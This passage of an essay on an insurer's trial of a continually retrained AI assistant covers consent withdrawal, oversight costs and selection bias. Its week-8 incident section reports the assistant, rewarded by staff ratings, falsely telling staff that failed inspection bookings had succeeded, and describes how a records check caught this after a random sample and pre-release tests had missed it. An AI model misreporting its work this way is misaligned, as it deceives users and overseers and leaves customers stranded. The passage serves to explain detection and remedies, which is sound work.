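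The model still contains what it learned from Ben. Every four weeks the vendor rebuilds it by training the frozen version on the feedback still in storage, so the week 8 rebuild leaves his out. After that, Ben influences the model only indirectly, through his colleagues' feedback.

Rebuilding the model after someone withdraws goes further than the official rules the company used as benchmarks. Under Article 60, withdrawal doesn't affect activities already carried out. The European Data Protection Board's draft requires an organisation to stop using the person's data and to delete or anonymise them, unless another legal basis justifies keeping them, but its section on withdrawal doesn't require retraining. The company can rebuild its model because it has only a few weeks of feedback from 300 people, whereas a vendor with millions of users might reasonably promise less.

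### An incident in week 8

The insurer's booking system sometimes fails to respond. At first the assistant told staff when it couldn't book an inspection, and they rated those replies poorly. In week 8, average satisfaction rises from 4.0 to 4.3, and the head of claims suggests extending the trial.

That Friday the vendor's software compares the assistant's replies with the booking records, as it does before every release. Staff had asked for 600 inspections, and 34 of the bookings had failed. The assistant had reported 30 of those 34 as done, which is 5% of all tasks and well over the 1% limit. Williams and colleagues found the same behaviour in their simulated booking experiment. The engineer on duty stops training and returns everyone to the frozen version within the hour.

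The random sample might have missed the problem. The false reports appeared in about 0.3% of conversations, so a sample of 150 had only a 39% chance of including one, and a reviewer who read that conversation would have seen a polite confirmation. The tests before release had also missed the problem, because the booking system never failed during them.

Earlier records show one false report in week 6 and five in week 7, both below the limit. Altogether, 36 customers are waiting for an inspector who isn't coming. They never agreed to take part in the trial, so the company calls them first and arranges new appointments. It then tells all 400 employees what happened and removes the missed inspections from the performance records of staff who had relied on the assistant.

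The vendor goes back to the week 5 checkpoint and sets aside the feedback from the three weeks after it. It changes the reward so that the booking records, rather than the user's rating, determine whether a booking succeeded. The new reward penalizes false reports but not honest reports of failure, however annoyed the user is. The vendor also adds a test in which the booking system fails. The monitor and the staff representatives then let the trial resume, with daily instead of weekly comparisons of replies and records.

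### What the protection costs

The reviewers' work takes about 22 hours a week, or a little over four minutes per participant. If live learning doesn't save each participant at least that much time each week over the frozen version, the company spends more time checking the assistant than it gains from retraining it. This comparison is worth making before the trial starts, and for many office tools the result may be a good reason to keep the model frozen.

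If the changing version would eventually save each of the 300 participants ten minutes a week, postponing it for six weeks also loses 300 hours of staff time. But the insurer used those weeks to find out that a style guide solved most of its problem.

Letting people refuse also reduces the data. The insurer loses a quarter of its potential feedback. In the Department for Business and Trade's pilot, only about 300 participants agreed to let the department analyse their data, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*.

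People who agree to take part may also differ from those who decline. Participants in the Australian government's Copilot trial volunteered, and the Digital Transformation Agency's *Methodological limitations* acknowledges that this introduced some selection bias. Suppose the insurer's 300 participants save 30 minutes a week each, while the 100 who declined would save only 10. The average for the whole company would be 25 minutes, so the trial's figure of 30 would be too high. The staggered start gives a fair comparison among volunteers but can't correct this error. The Department for Business and Trade reduced the problem by giving about 30% of its licences to randomly selected staff. The insurer could also invite a random group, as long as they were just as free to decline.

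### What a low-risk trial could leave out

Suppose the company wanted to test only an autocomplete tool that suggests the next few words of a letter. The tool couldn't book anything or send the letter, and employees would read each suggestion before accepting it. A single independent reviewer, instead of a full ethics board, could confirm that the risk is low. The company could replace the weekly reading of conversations with automatic checks and an occasional sample. It could skip the four-weekly rebuild, delete the feedback when the trial ends, and tell people at the start that their influence on the model would remain until then.

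An employer running a low-risk trial should still tell staff that the tool learns from them, let them refuse without penalty, and keep their feedback out of appraisals. These steps take little effort, and employees face the same pressure to agree even when the software is harmless. Similarly, the University of Utah opens minimal-risk studies to all employees but requires a specific plan for protecting their privacy whatever the level of risk.

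The company also needs to keep an earlier checkpoint and name someone who can restore it. If the vendor later wants the autocomplete tool to send letters by itself, the company should review the risk again before enabling this.
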